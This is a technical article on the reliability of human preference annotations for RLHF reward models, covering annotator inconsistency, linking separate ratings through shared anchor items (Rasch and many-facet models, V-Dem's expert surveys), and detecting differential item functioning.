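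*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, preferably with the repeat in a different session, and waiting one to two weeks in more thorough studies. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed 32% of their answers after three days. Two people drawn from the same population can disagree at most 50% of the time on average. If 32% were typical, the average τ on such comparisons could be no more than 2 × (0.50 − 0.32) = 0.36, unless many of the participants had changed their minds.

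Even a perfect estimate of τ doesn't explain why people differ. Saravanan and colleagues say the stable differences they find may come from values, but also from different rubrics or different readings of the task. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical. An annotator who always reads it as "informative" will give the same answers next month and pass any test of consistency. Stable mistakes about facts, such as the belief that Jacob Zuma is still president, also produce consistent answers.

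The remedy also depends on the cause. If annotators read the instructions differently, the developer can clarify them, and some of the disagreement should disappear. A personalized reward model trained on the original choices would preserve the misunderstanding as if it were a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest looking for such cases by interviewing annotators about how they understood the criteria and by testing for differential item functioning, which occurs when people at the same position on a scale respond differently to an item because of their group.

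### Evidence that annotators' judgments are unstable

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no settled view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, for many respondents and many policy issues, answers given at different times were almost uncorrelated. He called such answers "non-attitudes". Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotations are non-attitudes, and that others are preferences people construct on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

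They looked for evidence in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. They used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

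Both figures are hard to interpret. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved the same response. The others involved different responses, nearly always to identical prompts, and a participant who gives a good answer 80 points and a poor one 40 is not being inconsistent. The paper's robustness check counts 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. The paper does not explain why this differs from the main result. In PluriHarms, many of the pairs are requests for different things, and roughly 100 of the 240 differences go in the direction the researchers expected.

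The individual cases are more convincing. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 pairs of ratings in which the same person scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a correct explanation of geocaching 89 and then 15. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 were non-attitudes, mostly about greetings and facts, and that 14 were preferences constructed on the spot. In one of these 14, a person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model both 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced once and evasive the other time.

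These 44 cases show that such instability exists, but not how common it is, because the researchers selected pairs with large differences. The surrounding conversations may also have differed, and a reply that suits one conversation may not suit another.

PluriHarms provides a rate for a narrower question. Three pairs of prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words:

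| Request | Average harm rating, each wording | Annotators whose ratings differ by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |
| Reverse-engineer an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Educational background of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |

Many annotators shifted their ratings in the same direction between the two reactor prompts. One wording mentions "ignoring alarms" and the other "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms", and people may reasonably have found one more worrying. The security prompts are better evidence of individual instability, because the average ratings are almost equal even though more than a fifth of annotators changed their ratings by over 30 points. Almost everyone considered the Goldman Sachs questions harmless, which left little room for ratings to vary. The overall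 figure of 17% is a rough indication, because it comes from only three pairs of requests and one researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also scored how consistent each PluriHarms annotator was. They sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, measured the variance of each annotator's ratings within each theme, and divided it by the variance expected in a random set of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Most annotators averaged below 1. The scores spread out continuously, with no separate cluster of bad annotators, and traits such as age, education and politics hardly predicted them.

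The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some changes may therefore occur with any subset of annotators, and a comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many. The paper's main text reports that removing inconsistent annotators changes 18.6% of verdicts, but it doesn't explain how this figure relates to the 17 prompts.

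A more basic weakness of the ratio is that it involves no repeated judgments. Suppose one annotator rates five privacy prompts 90 each, and another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 according to how invasive they are. The second annotator has the higher ratio and so looks less consistent, even if both would give the same ratings again next week. This could explain part of the link between consistency and severity, since anyone who rates everything in a theme as very harmful gets a low ratio. Removing annotators with high ratios might therefore remove people with more lenient or more finely graded views, which are value differences that a pluralistic reward model should keep. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering improves reward models.

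### Hard cases

Repeated judgments avoid that weakness but have another. People with stable values may still be inconsistent when a case is close, so inconsistency doesn't show that they lack values. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator who sees two responses 2 units apart in reward picks the better one 88% of the time and repeats their earlier choice 79% of the time. If the responses are only 0.2 units apart, the same annotator repeats their choice about 50% of the time.

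Some evidence from PluriHarms supports this objection. In the researchers' statistical model, the inconsistency ratio varied more between themes (variance 0.036) than between annotators (0.008). However, close cases can't easily explain why someone would score the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. In reply to the related suggestion that annotators were careless, Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

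The identity for τ accounts for hard cases because it measures people's disagreement with one another and with themselves on the same comparisons. If a comparison is close for everyone, people often disagree with one another and equally often with themselves, so the gap stays at zero. A consistency score for each annotator doesn't account for how close the comparisons were. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend drawing repeats at random from the items each annotator has already judged, and excluding or reviewing people whose answers change too often. Under this method, annotators who happened to receive closer comparisons would look less reliable. To compare two annotators' consistency fairly, a developer needs to have them repeat the same comparisons.

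## How do shared anchor items put separate sets of ratings on one scale?

Having every annotator judge every comparison in a large dataset would cost too much. Examination boards face a similar problem when they have to compare results from students who took different tests, marked by different examiners. They usually put a few of the same questions, called anchor items, in every test. The answers to these questions show how the tests' scales relate. Testing specialists call this linking.

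### The Rasch model and its arbitrary zero

Many linking methods start from a formula that Georg Rasch published in 1960. If a person has ability θ and a question has difficulty δ, then

P(the person answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a person competing against a question instead of one response competing against another.

As with Bradley–Terry rewards, the data identify only differences, so anyone fitting the model has to choose where zero lies. A common choice is the average ability of the people who took the test. If two groups take different tests, this choice puts zero in a different place for each group. *Linking Item Response Model Parameters* (van der Linden and Barrett, 2015) describes linking as an adjustment for such arbitrary choices in separately fitted models.

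Suppose a North class and a South class each take a four-question test, with two questions in common. An analyst fits the Rasch model to each class separately and puts each class's average student at zero.

| | North's scale | South's scale | South after linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| North's own question 1 | −0.2 | – | – |
| North's own question 2 | 0.4 | – | – |
| Shared question 1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
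| Shared question 2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| South's own question 1 | – | −1.1 | −2.1 |
| South's own question 2 | – | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| Average student | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |

Before linking, the classes look equally able. The average student in each stands at zero and gets about half the questions right. But the shared questions look harder on South's scale, and since they are the same questions, the scales must differ. Fischer, Rohm and colleagues (2021), in *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests*, give the simplest correction:

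shift = (average difficulty of the anchors on the first scale) − (their average difficulty on the second scale)

The analyst adds this shift to every difficulty and ability on the second scale. Here the shift is −0.1 − 0.9 = −1.0, so the average South student is one unit below the average North student. This gap didn't show in the raw scores because South's own questions were easy. The analyst can also use the linked scale to predict answers that nobody observed, such as that an average North student would get South's first question right 89% of the time.

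Either shared question alone would have been enough to calculate a shift. The first gives −0.9 and the second −1.1, and they differ because the difficulties are estimates. Fischer and colleagues point out that one anchor would be enough if it fully represented the ability being measured and worked the same way for both groups. Few questions meet both conditions, so test designers use several and average the shifts.

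### Finding the stretch as well as the shift

The Rasch model assumes that every question is equally good at separating able people from less able ones. In the model that Lewis and Tausanovitch used for senators and voters, some items divide people more sharply than others. Two scales can therefore differ in the size of their units as well as in their zero points, and one shared item can determine both differences.

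Suppose the shared item has sharpness β and cut point c on the first scale, and sharpness β′ and cut point c′ on the second. We want the numbers A (the stretch) and B (the shift) that convert any position x′ on the second scale to a position Ax′ + B on the first. The chance of each answer must stay the same, so for every x′

β(Ax′ + B − c) = β′(x′ − c′)

Matching the terms that contain x′ gives A = β′/β. Matching the remaining terms gives B = c − Ac′.

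In the earlier example, after rescaling, a senator was at position 5 and a bill had a sharpness of 1 and a cut point of 4. Suppose voters had also answered a question about that bill, and the sharpness and cut point estimated from their answers were 2 and 0.5. Then A = 1/2 = 0.5 and B = 0.5 − (0.5 × 4) = −1.5, so the senator's position on the voters' scale is 0.5 × 5 − 1.5 = 1.

With several shared items, analysts often use the mean and sigma method. It stretches one scale by the ratio of the standard deviations of the items' cut points on the two scales, then shifts it so that the averages match. The method also works with shared people, using their estimated abilities instead of cut points. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* (2024) describes it for two groups of essay writers with some members in common. But people who take both tests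 have more work and may improve with practice, so test organizers generally prefer to share tasks and raters, according to *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* (Uto, 2020).

### Strict raters and able students

Essays and spoken answers need people to rate them, and some raters are stricter than others. The many-facet Rasch model adds a term for this:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = ability − task difficulty − rater severity − Fₖ

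Here Pₖ is the chance of a rating in category k, and Fₖ measures how hard it is to get from category k − 1 to category k. If each rater sees only their own students, able students with a strict rater can get the same ratings as weaker students with a lenient one. Similarly, Linacre's ratings could not show whether the people were weaker or the task was harder.

Medical schools that hold the same practical exam at several sites often have this problem, because the examiners at each site see only that site's students. One remedy is to film some students and ask examiners at every site to score the same videos. Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, simulated this method with 60 students, 12 exam stations and 48 examiners, using values from a real exam. In their standard setup, 80% of the examiners each scored four videos.

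When the two simulated schools differed in strictness by 20% of the marking scale, and the stricter school had correspondingly better students, adjusting the scores removed 71% of the error and made 92% of the students' scores more accurate. When the schools were equally strict, the same adjustment increased the error by 2%. With only two videos and half the examiners taking part, the increase was 22%, because the model treated random variation in a few video scores as a real difference between groups of examiners. Likewise, if a developer estimates differences between annotators from only a few shared comparisons, some of the estimated differences will be noise.

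Yeates and McCray therefore recommend checking the video scores first and considering an adjustment only if the sites differ by at least roughly 10% of the scale. They cite an exam shared by four UK medical schools as an example of a difference that large, with examiners' average standards differing by 16.3%.

### Which patterns of overlap work

Some overlap is not always enough to put ratings on one scale. Uto explains that for a many-facet model, at least two of the three elements (students, tasks and raters) must partly overlap between tests. *Item response theory model highlighting rating scale of a rubric* (2024) gives a rule for exams in which only a few raters see each student. Every student needs at least two raters, and the pairings must change during the exam. If raters 1 and 2 always work together, and so do raters 3 and 4, the raters within each pair are linked but the two pairs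 aren't linked to each other.

Even a large dataset can depend on a few such links. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analyzed 142,030 marks from a clinical exam for UK physicians and found that all the examiners could be placed on one scale. But the data from only the eighth and ninth sittings of the exam fell into 19 unconnected parts, while the data from the first and ninth sittings were connected. Dividing a preference dataset by language or date may break its links in the same way.

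### How many anchors, and which ones

Adding deliberate links to a large rating project can take little effort. Myford and Wolfe (2000), in *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, studied a scoring session for the Test of Spoken English in which pairs of raters had few examinees in common. Every rater also scored the same six benchmark tapes. The researchers then compared the links that different subsets of the tapes provided. All the subsets connected the raters well enough to place them on one scale, but some gave more stable results:

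| Benchmark tapes | Stability of the link |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring speakers | Most stable |
| Speakers whose performance varied between questions | Fairly stable |
| Speakers whose performance was similar throughout | Less stable |
| Middle-scoring speakers | Less stable |
| Low-scoring speakers | Least stable |

The tapes of uneven speakers were harder to rate than the tapes of consistent ones, but they linked the sets of ratings better. This may be because an uneven performance requires raters to use more of the scale, which shows more about where each rater sets the boundaries between scores.

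In simulations, Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, found that the size of the linking set, its position on the scale and its fit to the model hardly affected estimates for examinees and tasks. Estimates for raters were also fairly robust but suffered more when the linking set was smaller. These results are more reassuring for an exam board, which mainly wants accurate scores for examinees, than for a developer studying disagreement, who wants accurate estimates for the annotators, who correspond to the raters.

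Uto's simulations, which give the most detailed numbers, link a new test to an earlier one by fixing the values of the shared tasks and raters at their earlier estimates. Uto counted a link as accurate if its error was about as low as it would be for two tests with similar students, tasks and raters, which need no linking. The differences in the table are in standard deviations of student ability.

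| Simulated test | Shared tasks plus shared raters needed |
|---|---|
| 100 students, 10 tasks, 10 raters who rate everything; abilities differ by 0.2 | 2 |
| The same, but abilities differ by 0.5 | 3 |
| The same, but task difficulty or rater severity also differs by 0.5 | 5 or 6 |
| Abilities differ by 0.5 and only 2 of the 10 raters judge each performance | 6 |
| 1,000 students, 5 tasks; 4 of 20 raters judge each performance | 10 |
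| 1,000 students, 5 tasks; 2 of 20 raters judge each performance | 12 |

The simulations suggest that small tests need fewer shared tasks and raters than Linacre's older rule of thumb, which recommended at least five of each, and that large, sparse tests need more. When about half of the shared raters and tasks changed slightly between tests, one or two more were needed. The totals for the largest tests also mean a lot of overlap. For example, one combination that reached 12 included three of the five tasks and nine of the 20 raters.

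Preference data are usually much sparser than anything in Uto's table. In the sparsest simulation, one rater in ten judged each performance, while in HelpSteer3-Preference, fewer than one annotator in a thousand judged each comparison. In *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation*, Casabianca, Donoghue and colleagues (2023) study sets of deliberately shared work as a remedy for the same problem in large-scale testing. Models of rater effects need well-connected ratings, but common rating designs there leave much of the data missing.

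The number of anchors needed also depends on how well the model fits. A textbook rule for large collections of questions is that anchors should make up about 20% of a test. Fischer and colleagues simulated a series of four 25-question tests, with three to nine anchors between each test and the next. When all the questions followed the Rasch model, three anchors were enough to estimate average growth without bias. When the questions differed moderately in sharpness, which the Rasch model ignores, the estimates were generally slightly too low unless there were nine anchors. With only three, the errors accumulated from one test to the next. Fischer and colleagues recommend seven anchors in this situation, or 28% of the test.

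They also tried fitting all four tests at once, instead of fitting them separately and linking the results, but only 51% of these combined fits reached a solution. This suggests that pooling all annotators in one model and relying on the software to use the anchors automatically can be fragile when there are few anchors.

### V-Dem's experts and hypothetical countries

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) has worked for more than a decade on a problem much like the one annotation projects face. Over 5,000 experts have rated features of political systems, such as freedom from political killings, usually on a scale from 0 to 4. The project aims for five experts per country and topic, but most experts rate only one country. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues note in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (2026) that one expert's "somewhat" may be another's "mostly". An apparent difference between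 two countries could therefore come from how their experts use the scale.

V-Dem's model assumes that each country has a true position on a continuous scale in each period. Each expert perceives that position with some error and converts it to a rating using personal thresholds. Suppose one expert sets the threshold between "somewhat respected" and "mostly respected" at 0.5, and another sets it at 1.0. If both perceive a country at 0.8, the first rates it "mostly" and the second "somewhat". The model can estimate relative thresholds well for experts on the same country because they often rate more than a century of the same history. Comparing experts on different countries requires other links, and V-Dem has three kinds.

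- Bridge coders rate at least one additional country over a long period. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, put their number at 600 to 700, or about one expert in eight. On average they rate 2.5 countries each.
- Lateral coders rate several additional countries at a single point in time, usually 2012. About 350 experts have done this, for an average of 5.5 countries.
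- Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary countries, which experts can rate without knowing any particular country. V-Dem first used them in 2015–16, with 116 vignettes for 31 questions and 599 experts from 94 countries. They now cover nearly all of its expert questions.

V-Dem's researchers wrote the vignettes to fall near the thresholds between ratings, where small differences between experts are most likely to show. In the example above, a vignette at 0.8 would reveal that the second expert has the higher threshold, but both experts would give a vignette at 3 the same rating. Experts who choose to rate vignettes typically do so for a random fifth of their questions. V-Dem replaces vignettes that experts order inconsistently, and replaced about 20% of them in 2018.

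V-Dem has also changed how it chooses bridges. At first it encouraged experts to add countries with very different histories, because varied ratings reveal more of an expert's thresholds. It now asks them to add countries that have few bridge coders. *Evaluating and Improving Item Response Theory Models for Cross-National Expert Surveys* (Pemstein, Tzelgov and Wang, 2015) uses simulations to study how much bridging a common scale requires when thresholds differ between countries and some countries hardly change over time. It also develops search methods for finding the most useful additional bridges.

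V-Dem still has less bridging than it needs. Coppedge and colleagues say that even its extensive bridge coding is "not sufficient" to solve the problem of comparing countries, and Pemstein and colleagues say that the overlap does not completely identify a common scale. Countries with constant ratings are especially hard to place. If all of a country's experts rate it 4 out of 4 every year, the ratings show that the country is above each expert's top threshold but not how far above. With a standard version of the model, several northern European countries with perfect ratings moved toward the middle of the scale because there was too little information to keep them at the top.

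To prevent this, V-Dem now uses each country's average rating as the starting point and lets the model move away from it when the data justify it. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes experts apply the same thresholds unless there is evidence that they don't, and that it can't correct for different thresholds where bridges are scarce. A developer who did the same would be assuming that annotators have the same values wherever they share too few comparisons to show otherwise.

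### What an anchor comparison fixes

An anchor comparison is a prompt with two responses that all annotators judge, or that at least some annotators from every group judge. Exam boards and V-Dem estimate how lenient each rater is, but leniency cancels out when people choose between two responses. Anchor comparisons can help with the two remaining differences between annotators, which are how decisive they are and how they weigh features of the responses.

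The two earlier annotators picked the better response 82% and 62% of the time on different comparisons, so the second might have been less decisive or might have judged closer pairs. Now suppose both judge the same anchors and see the same reward gap d between the responses. Their log-odds of choosing the better response are s₁d and s₂d, where s₁ and s₂ measure their decisiveness. The ratio of these log-odds is s₁/s₂, so we can compare the annotators' decisiveness without knowing d. If they pick the better response 82% and 62% of the time on these anchors, the log-odds are about 1.5 and 0.5, and the first annotator is about three times as decisive. If both pick it 82% of the time, they are equally decisive, and the second annotator's other comparisons must have been closer.

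If each annotator judged about 40 anchors, a gap between 82% and 62% would be twice its standard error. *WebGPT* gave all its labelers enough of the same comparisons to reach that number. The average HelpSteer3-Preference annotator made too few judgments to reach it, even if all of them had been on anchors. Groups are easier to compare because each member needs to judge only a few anchors.

Very close comparisons make poor anchors for measuring decisiveness, because decisive and indecisive annotators alike split evenly between equally good responses. Very easy comparisons are also uninformative if everyone chooses the same response. For an annotator whose decisiveness is 1, a judgment is most informative when the reward gap is about 2.4 units, at which point the annotator picks the better response about 92% of the time.

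Feature weights require anchors of several kinds. Take the earlier pair of annotators, one of whom cared only about length and the other only about caution. An anchor with a long, cautious response against a short, blunt one reveals only the sum of each annotator's two weights. A second anchor, with a long, blunt response against a short, cautious one, reveals the difference between them:

| Annotator | Log-odds, first anchor (length + caution) | Log-odds, second anchor (length − caution) | Weight on length | Weight on caution |
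|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Second | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Half the sum of the two log-odds is the weight on length, and half their difference is the weight on caution. With ten features, an analyst would need at least ten anchors that vary the features independently. If a feature matters more on some topics than others, the analyst would need separate anchors for those topics. For example, annotators D and E, who judged hedged replies to medical and political questions respectively, could both judge anchors about politics. With about eight judgments each, a difference between 73% and 27% would be twice its standard error. These judgments could distinguish the two worlds in the earlier example, but they would not show whether D and E agree about hedging in general.

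### When the differences are the subject

Exam boards and V-Dem estimate differences between raters to remove them and recover one true score for each student or country, but someone studying value disagreement wants to keep those differences. For example, V-Dem's researchers found that experts from a country tend to judge it more harshly than other experts do, and their model can correct for this as a difference in thresholds. If one group of annotators rated insults as more harmful than another group, the same model could correct for that too, although the difference might reflect values that a pluralistic reward model should represent.

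A many-facet model can also miss disagreement entirely, because it gives each rater only one number for severity. Two raters who disagree about which of two essays is better can have the same average severity, and the model would then treat their conflict as random error. A developer who uses such a model therefore needs to check the leftover errors as well as the severity estimates, to see whether some annotators consistently depart from the model in the same direction.

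Linking two exams also assumes that a shared question is equally difficult for both groups. Using one anchor comparison to measure decisiveness similarly assumes that annotators see the same reward gap between the two responses, which is harder to defend. An annotator who chooses the more accurate response only 62% of the time may be indecisive or may care less about accuracy, and one anchor can't distinguish the two.

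Using several different anchors can help distinguish differences in decisiveness from differences in values. If two annotators' log-odds differ by the same factor on every anchor, analysts conventionally attribute the factor to decisiveness, as in the earlier example of accuracy and brevity. But suppose one annotator has log-odds of 2 on an accuracy anchor and 1 on a brevity anchor, while another has 1 and 2. No single factor converts one pair into the other, so the annotators must weigh accuracy and brevity differently, provided they read the anchors in the same way.

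Uto's simulations and those of Fischer and colleagues use anchors to place two tests on a single scale of ability. Comparing annotators' values requires estimating a separate weight for every relevant feature, often from far fewer judgments per person, so the numbers of anchors from testing research are best treated as minimums.

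## What if the anchor items themselves are read differently by different groups?

Anchor items put two groups on one scale only if they work the same way in both groups. To check this, an analyst must compare the groups' answers on a common scale, but building that scale requires anchors. Halpin (2024), in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*, calls the two tasks "two sides of the same problem". Testing specialists have written about this circularity since at least 1982.

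The anchors are comparisons that both groups of annotators saw, so we can compare the groups' choices on any one of them directly, without a common scale. If 73% of one group and 62% of the other pick the more accurate response, the groups' choices differ on that comparison. The reasoning becomes circular when an analyst uses that comparison to interpret the groups' choices on other comparisons.

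### A formal definition

An item has differential item functioning (DIF) if people at the same position on the underlying scale respond differently to it because of their group. For example, a math question about baseball scores may be harder for students who have never watched baseball than for equally able students who have. In the Rasch model, where the chance of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty, we can write this as

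P(correct answer to question j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δⱼ − γⱼx)))

Here θ is the person's ability, δⱼ is the question's difficulty for group 1, and x is 0 for people in group 1 and 1 for those in group 2. The number γⱼ is the extra difficulty for group 2, and the question has DIF if γⱼ is not zero. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar formula in which questions can also differ in sharpness.

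The groups may also differ in ability, a difference specialists call "impact". We can't fully separate impact from DIF using the answers alone. If we add the same number to every γⱼ and to the ability of everyone in group 2, the two changes cancel and the probability of every answer stays the same. A group that is one unit less able therefore produces the same data as an equally able group that finds every question one unit harder.

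### Three questions and no culprit

The added number also cancels when we subtract one question's γ from another's. Bechger and Maris (2014), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, use this to argue that we can identify the relative difficulty of two items but not the difficulty of a single item. They therefore define DIF for pairs of items.

Suppose two classes, North and South, take the same three-question test, and an analyst first fits the Rasch model to each class separately, setting each class's average ability to zero.

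| | North | South, before linking | South, linked by question 1 | South, linked by question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Question 2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Question 3 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average student | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −1.8 |

If question 1 is the anchor, question 3 looks 1.0 harder for South than for North. If question 3 is the anchor, questions 1 and 2 each look 1.0 easier for South. If the groups are linked by the average of all three, every question seems to differ in difficulty between them. All these versions predict exactly the same answers, but South's average student is 0.8 below North's when question 1 is the anchor and 1.8 below when question 3 is.

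The difference in difficulty between two questions doesn't depend on the anchor. However we link the scales, questions 1 and 2 are 0.5 apart in both classes, while question 3 is 1.0 harder than question 1 for North and 2.0 harder for South. We can't tell from this whether question 1 or question 3 is responsible for the mismatch. Halpin accepts that comparing pairs avoids the circularity but considers the inability to test individual items a practical shortcoming. The number of pairs also grows quickly, and a test with 27 questions has 351.

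### Why the problem is harder for values

Exam designers who find a question with DIF can rewrite it or drop it, because the other questions measure the same ability. When groups of annotators differ on a comparison, that comparison can't serve as an anchor, but the difference may also be the value disagreement that the developer wants to find.

Suppose two groups judge three anchors, each of which tests one feature:

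| Anchor | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the more accurate response | 73% (log-odds 1.0) | 62% (log-odds 0.5) |
| Picks the briefer response | 73% (log-odds 1.0) | 62% (log-odds 0.5) |
| Picks the more cautious response | 73% (log-odds 1.0) | 82% (log-odds 1.5) |

If the accuracy anchor sets the scale, group 2 is half as decisive as group 1 and cares three times as much about caution. If the caution anchor sets the scale, group 2 is one and a half times as decisive and cares a third as much about accuracy and brevity. Both versions predict the same choices, and in both, group 2 cares more about caution relative to accuracy than group 1 does.

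The choice of anchor matters once a developer combines the groups. If the developer averages the two groups' rewards, caution counts twice as much as accuracy under the first version and one and a half times as much under the second, so the two versions would rank some responses differently.

Dropping the anchor that behaves differently from the rest would be worse. A developer who removed anchors until the others worked alike would discard the caution anchor, which is the only evidence in the table that the groups weigh features differently. The groups would then appear to differ only in decisiveness.

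A classic 1977 technique from survey research risks a similar error. It adjusts people's ratings of politicians by assuming that everyone perceives each politician identically, so it attributes systematic differences in ratings to how people use the scale. Jessee's *Estimating Individuals’ Political Perceptions While Adjusting for Differential Item Functioning* replaces that assumption with anchoring vignettes, the kind of short description that V-Dem gives its experts. When applied to Americans' ratings of parties and politicians, the new method attributes most of the variation to something other than scale use. However, it still assumes that people read the vignettes in the same way.

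### Choosing anchors

*Using restricted factor analysis to select anchor items* explains that some analysts choose anchors from prior knowledge or expert advice, while others use the answers to find suitable items. Expert advice is riskier for values than for exams, because an expert who says that two groups see the same reward gap in a comparison has already answered part of the question under study.

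A simple way to use the answers is to test each item with all the others as anchors. This works if the DIF is balanced, so that items favoring one group cancel out items favoring the other. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, simulated tests in which the DIF all favored the same group. When 40% of the items had DIF, this method wrongly flagged up to 25% of the items without it, although the intended rate was 5%. Larger samples increased the error because the test could then detect smaller distortions caused by the anchors with DIF.

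Another approach, called purification, starts with a provisional set of anchors, tests the items, removes from the set those that show DIF, and repeats. Halpin cites 2015 work by Kopf, Zeileis and Strobl showing that purification can produce too many false alarms once a quarter or more of the items favor the same group. Chen and colleagues object that the reported p-values are also unreliable, because each round reuses the data that selected the anchors but treats the anchors as known in advance.

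Strobl and colleagues also tried two methods that were more careful and had done best in an earlier comparison. The first tests each item with every other item in turn as the only anchor, then keeps the four best items as anchors. The second adds anchors one at a time. Both kept false alarms near 5% when 20% of the items had DIF, but at 40% the second produced too many false alarms in small and medium samples. It also explicitly assumes that most items are free of DIF. Strobl and colleagues point out that with real data, there is no way to check whether the selection worked.

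### Letting the majority of items decide

Newer methods don't require anyone to name anchors. They look for the difference between the two scales that most of the questions support. In the three-question example, the questions imply differences of 0.8, 0.8 and 1.8, so the methods would choose 0.8.

Chen and colleagues choose the scale that minimizes the sum of the absolute DIF effects. In the Rasch model, this means using the median difference, which is 0.8 here. That sum is then 1.0, compared with 2.0 if question 3 is the anchor. They prove that the rule finds the true scale if a large enough share of the items has no DIF, and their method gives valid confidence intervals and p-values for each item.

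Strobl and colleagues use the Gini index, a measure of income inequality in economics, to look for a scale on which a few items have a lot of DIF and the rest have little or none. With three items, the index is at most 0.67, which it reaches when one item has all the DIF. It is 0.67 if question 1 is the anchor and 0.33 if question 3 is.

Halpin treats items with DIF as outliers. The method estimates the difference between the scales, giving less weight to items far from the current estimate and none to those beyond a cutoff. Halpin developed it for studies of human development across cultures, where researchers often translate or adapt a test without knowing in advance which items this will change. With a suitable starting value, the estimate's error stays bounded as long as fewer than half of the items have DIF. Halpin acknowledges that this is a weak guarantee and uses simulations to show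 how the method performs as the share of items with DIF approaches one half.

All three methods flag question 3 because it doesn't match the other two. This is often reasonable for an exam, since experts have worked hard to make most questions measure the intended ability. But when Strobl and colleagues gave 60% of the simulated items the same amount of DIF, the methods treated those items as normal and flagged the other 40%. Strobl and colleagues argue that the two answers are "equally valid" because each set of items is internally consistent. They recommend inspecting every scale on which many items agree, not only the best one, since a second cluster of items may measure something else that differs between the groups.

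Such clusters are expected in preference data because annotators care about several features at once. The majority is also a majority of comparisons, not of people. If a developer writes six anchors about accuracy and four about caution, these methods will tend to treat accuracy as the common standard and caution as the exception. Adding four more caution anchors could reverse that result even if no annotator changed their mind.

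### Testing the anchors for senators and voters

Lewis and Tausanovitch tested whether shared items work the same way for US senators and survey respondents. If the groups share only one item, the analyst can always stretch and shift one group's scale until the item's sharpness and cut point match across groups, so the item will appear to work the same way even if it doesn't.

If the groups share several items, each item gives its own estimate of the stretch and shift. These estimates should agree, apart from sampling error, if all the items work alike. Lewis and Tausanovitch checked this by fitting one model in which each shared item had the same sharpness and cut point for everyone, and another in which these values could differ between senators and respondents.

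The main data came from a survey by the political scientist Stephen Jessee. Respondents read short descriptions of measures the Senate had voted on, such as an amendment requiring gun makers and sellers to include child safety locks, and said how they would vote. The survey covered 27 measures, and the average respondent gave an opinion on a random 11 of them. The average senator had voted on 23 of the 27 and on hundreds of other measures.

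| | Same item values for both groups | Separate item values |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −41,906 | −40,775 |
| Correct predictions, all choices | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| Correct predictions, respondents' answers | 75.9% | 76.0% |
| Correct predictions, senators' votes on shared items | 81.4% | 88.3% |
| Correct predictions, senators' other votes | 91.8% | 91.8% |

The separate model has 54 extra item values, but two of them are used to set the second group's scale, so it has 52 more free parameters. If the items worked the same way in both groups, standard theory suggests that these parameters would raise the log-likelihood by about 26, but it rose by 1,131. The separate model also fit clearly better on a measure that penalizes extra parameters.

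Overall accuracy hardly changed because the problem affected only a small part of the data. The respondents greatly outnumbered the senators, so the first model's item values fit the respondents, and it mispredicted the senators. On the shared items, it lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy for senators. Always guessing the more popular vote would have been right 64.8% of the time, so the loss was almost a third of the separate model's advantage over guessing. A pooled reward model could mispredict a small group of annotators in the same way while its overall accuracy looked normal. A developer would have to check each group's accuracy on the shared comparisons to notice the problem.

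The failure also undermines conclusions about how close senators are to the public. Lewis and Tausanovitch moved the senators along the scale and let the item values adjust. Moving them by half a standard deviation, or nearly doubling their spread, worsened the fit only about as much as the assumption that the items worked alike already had. Anyone who accepts that assumption despite its poor fit should therefore also accept a wide range of positions for the senators.

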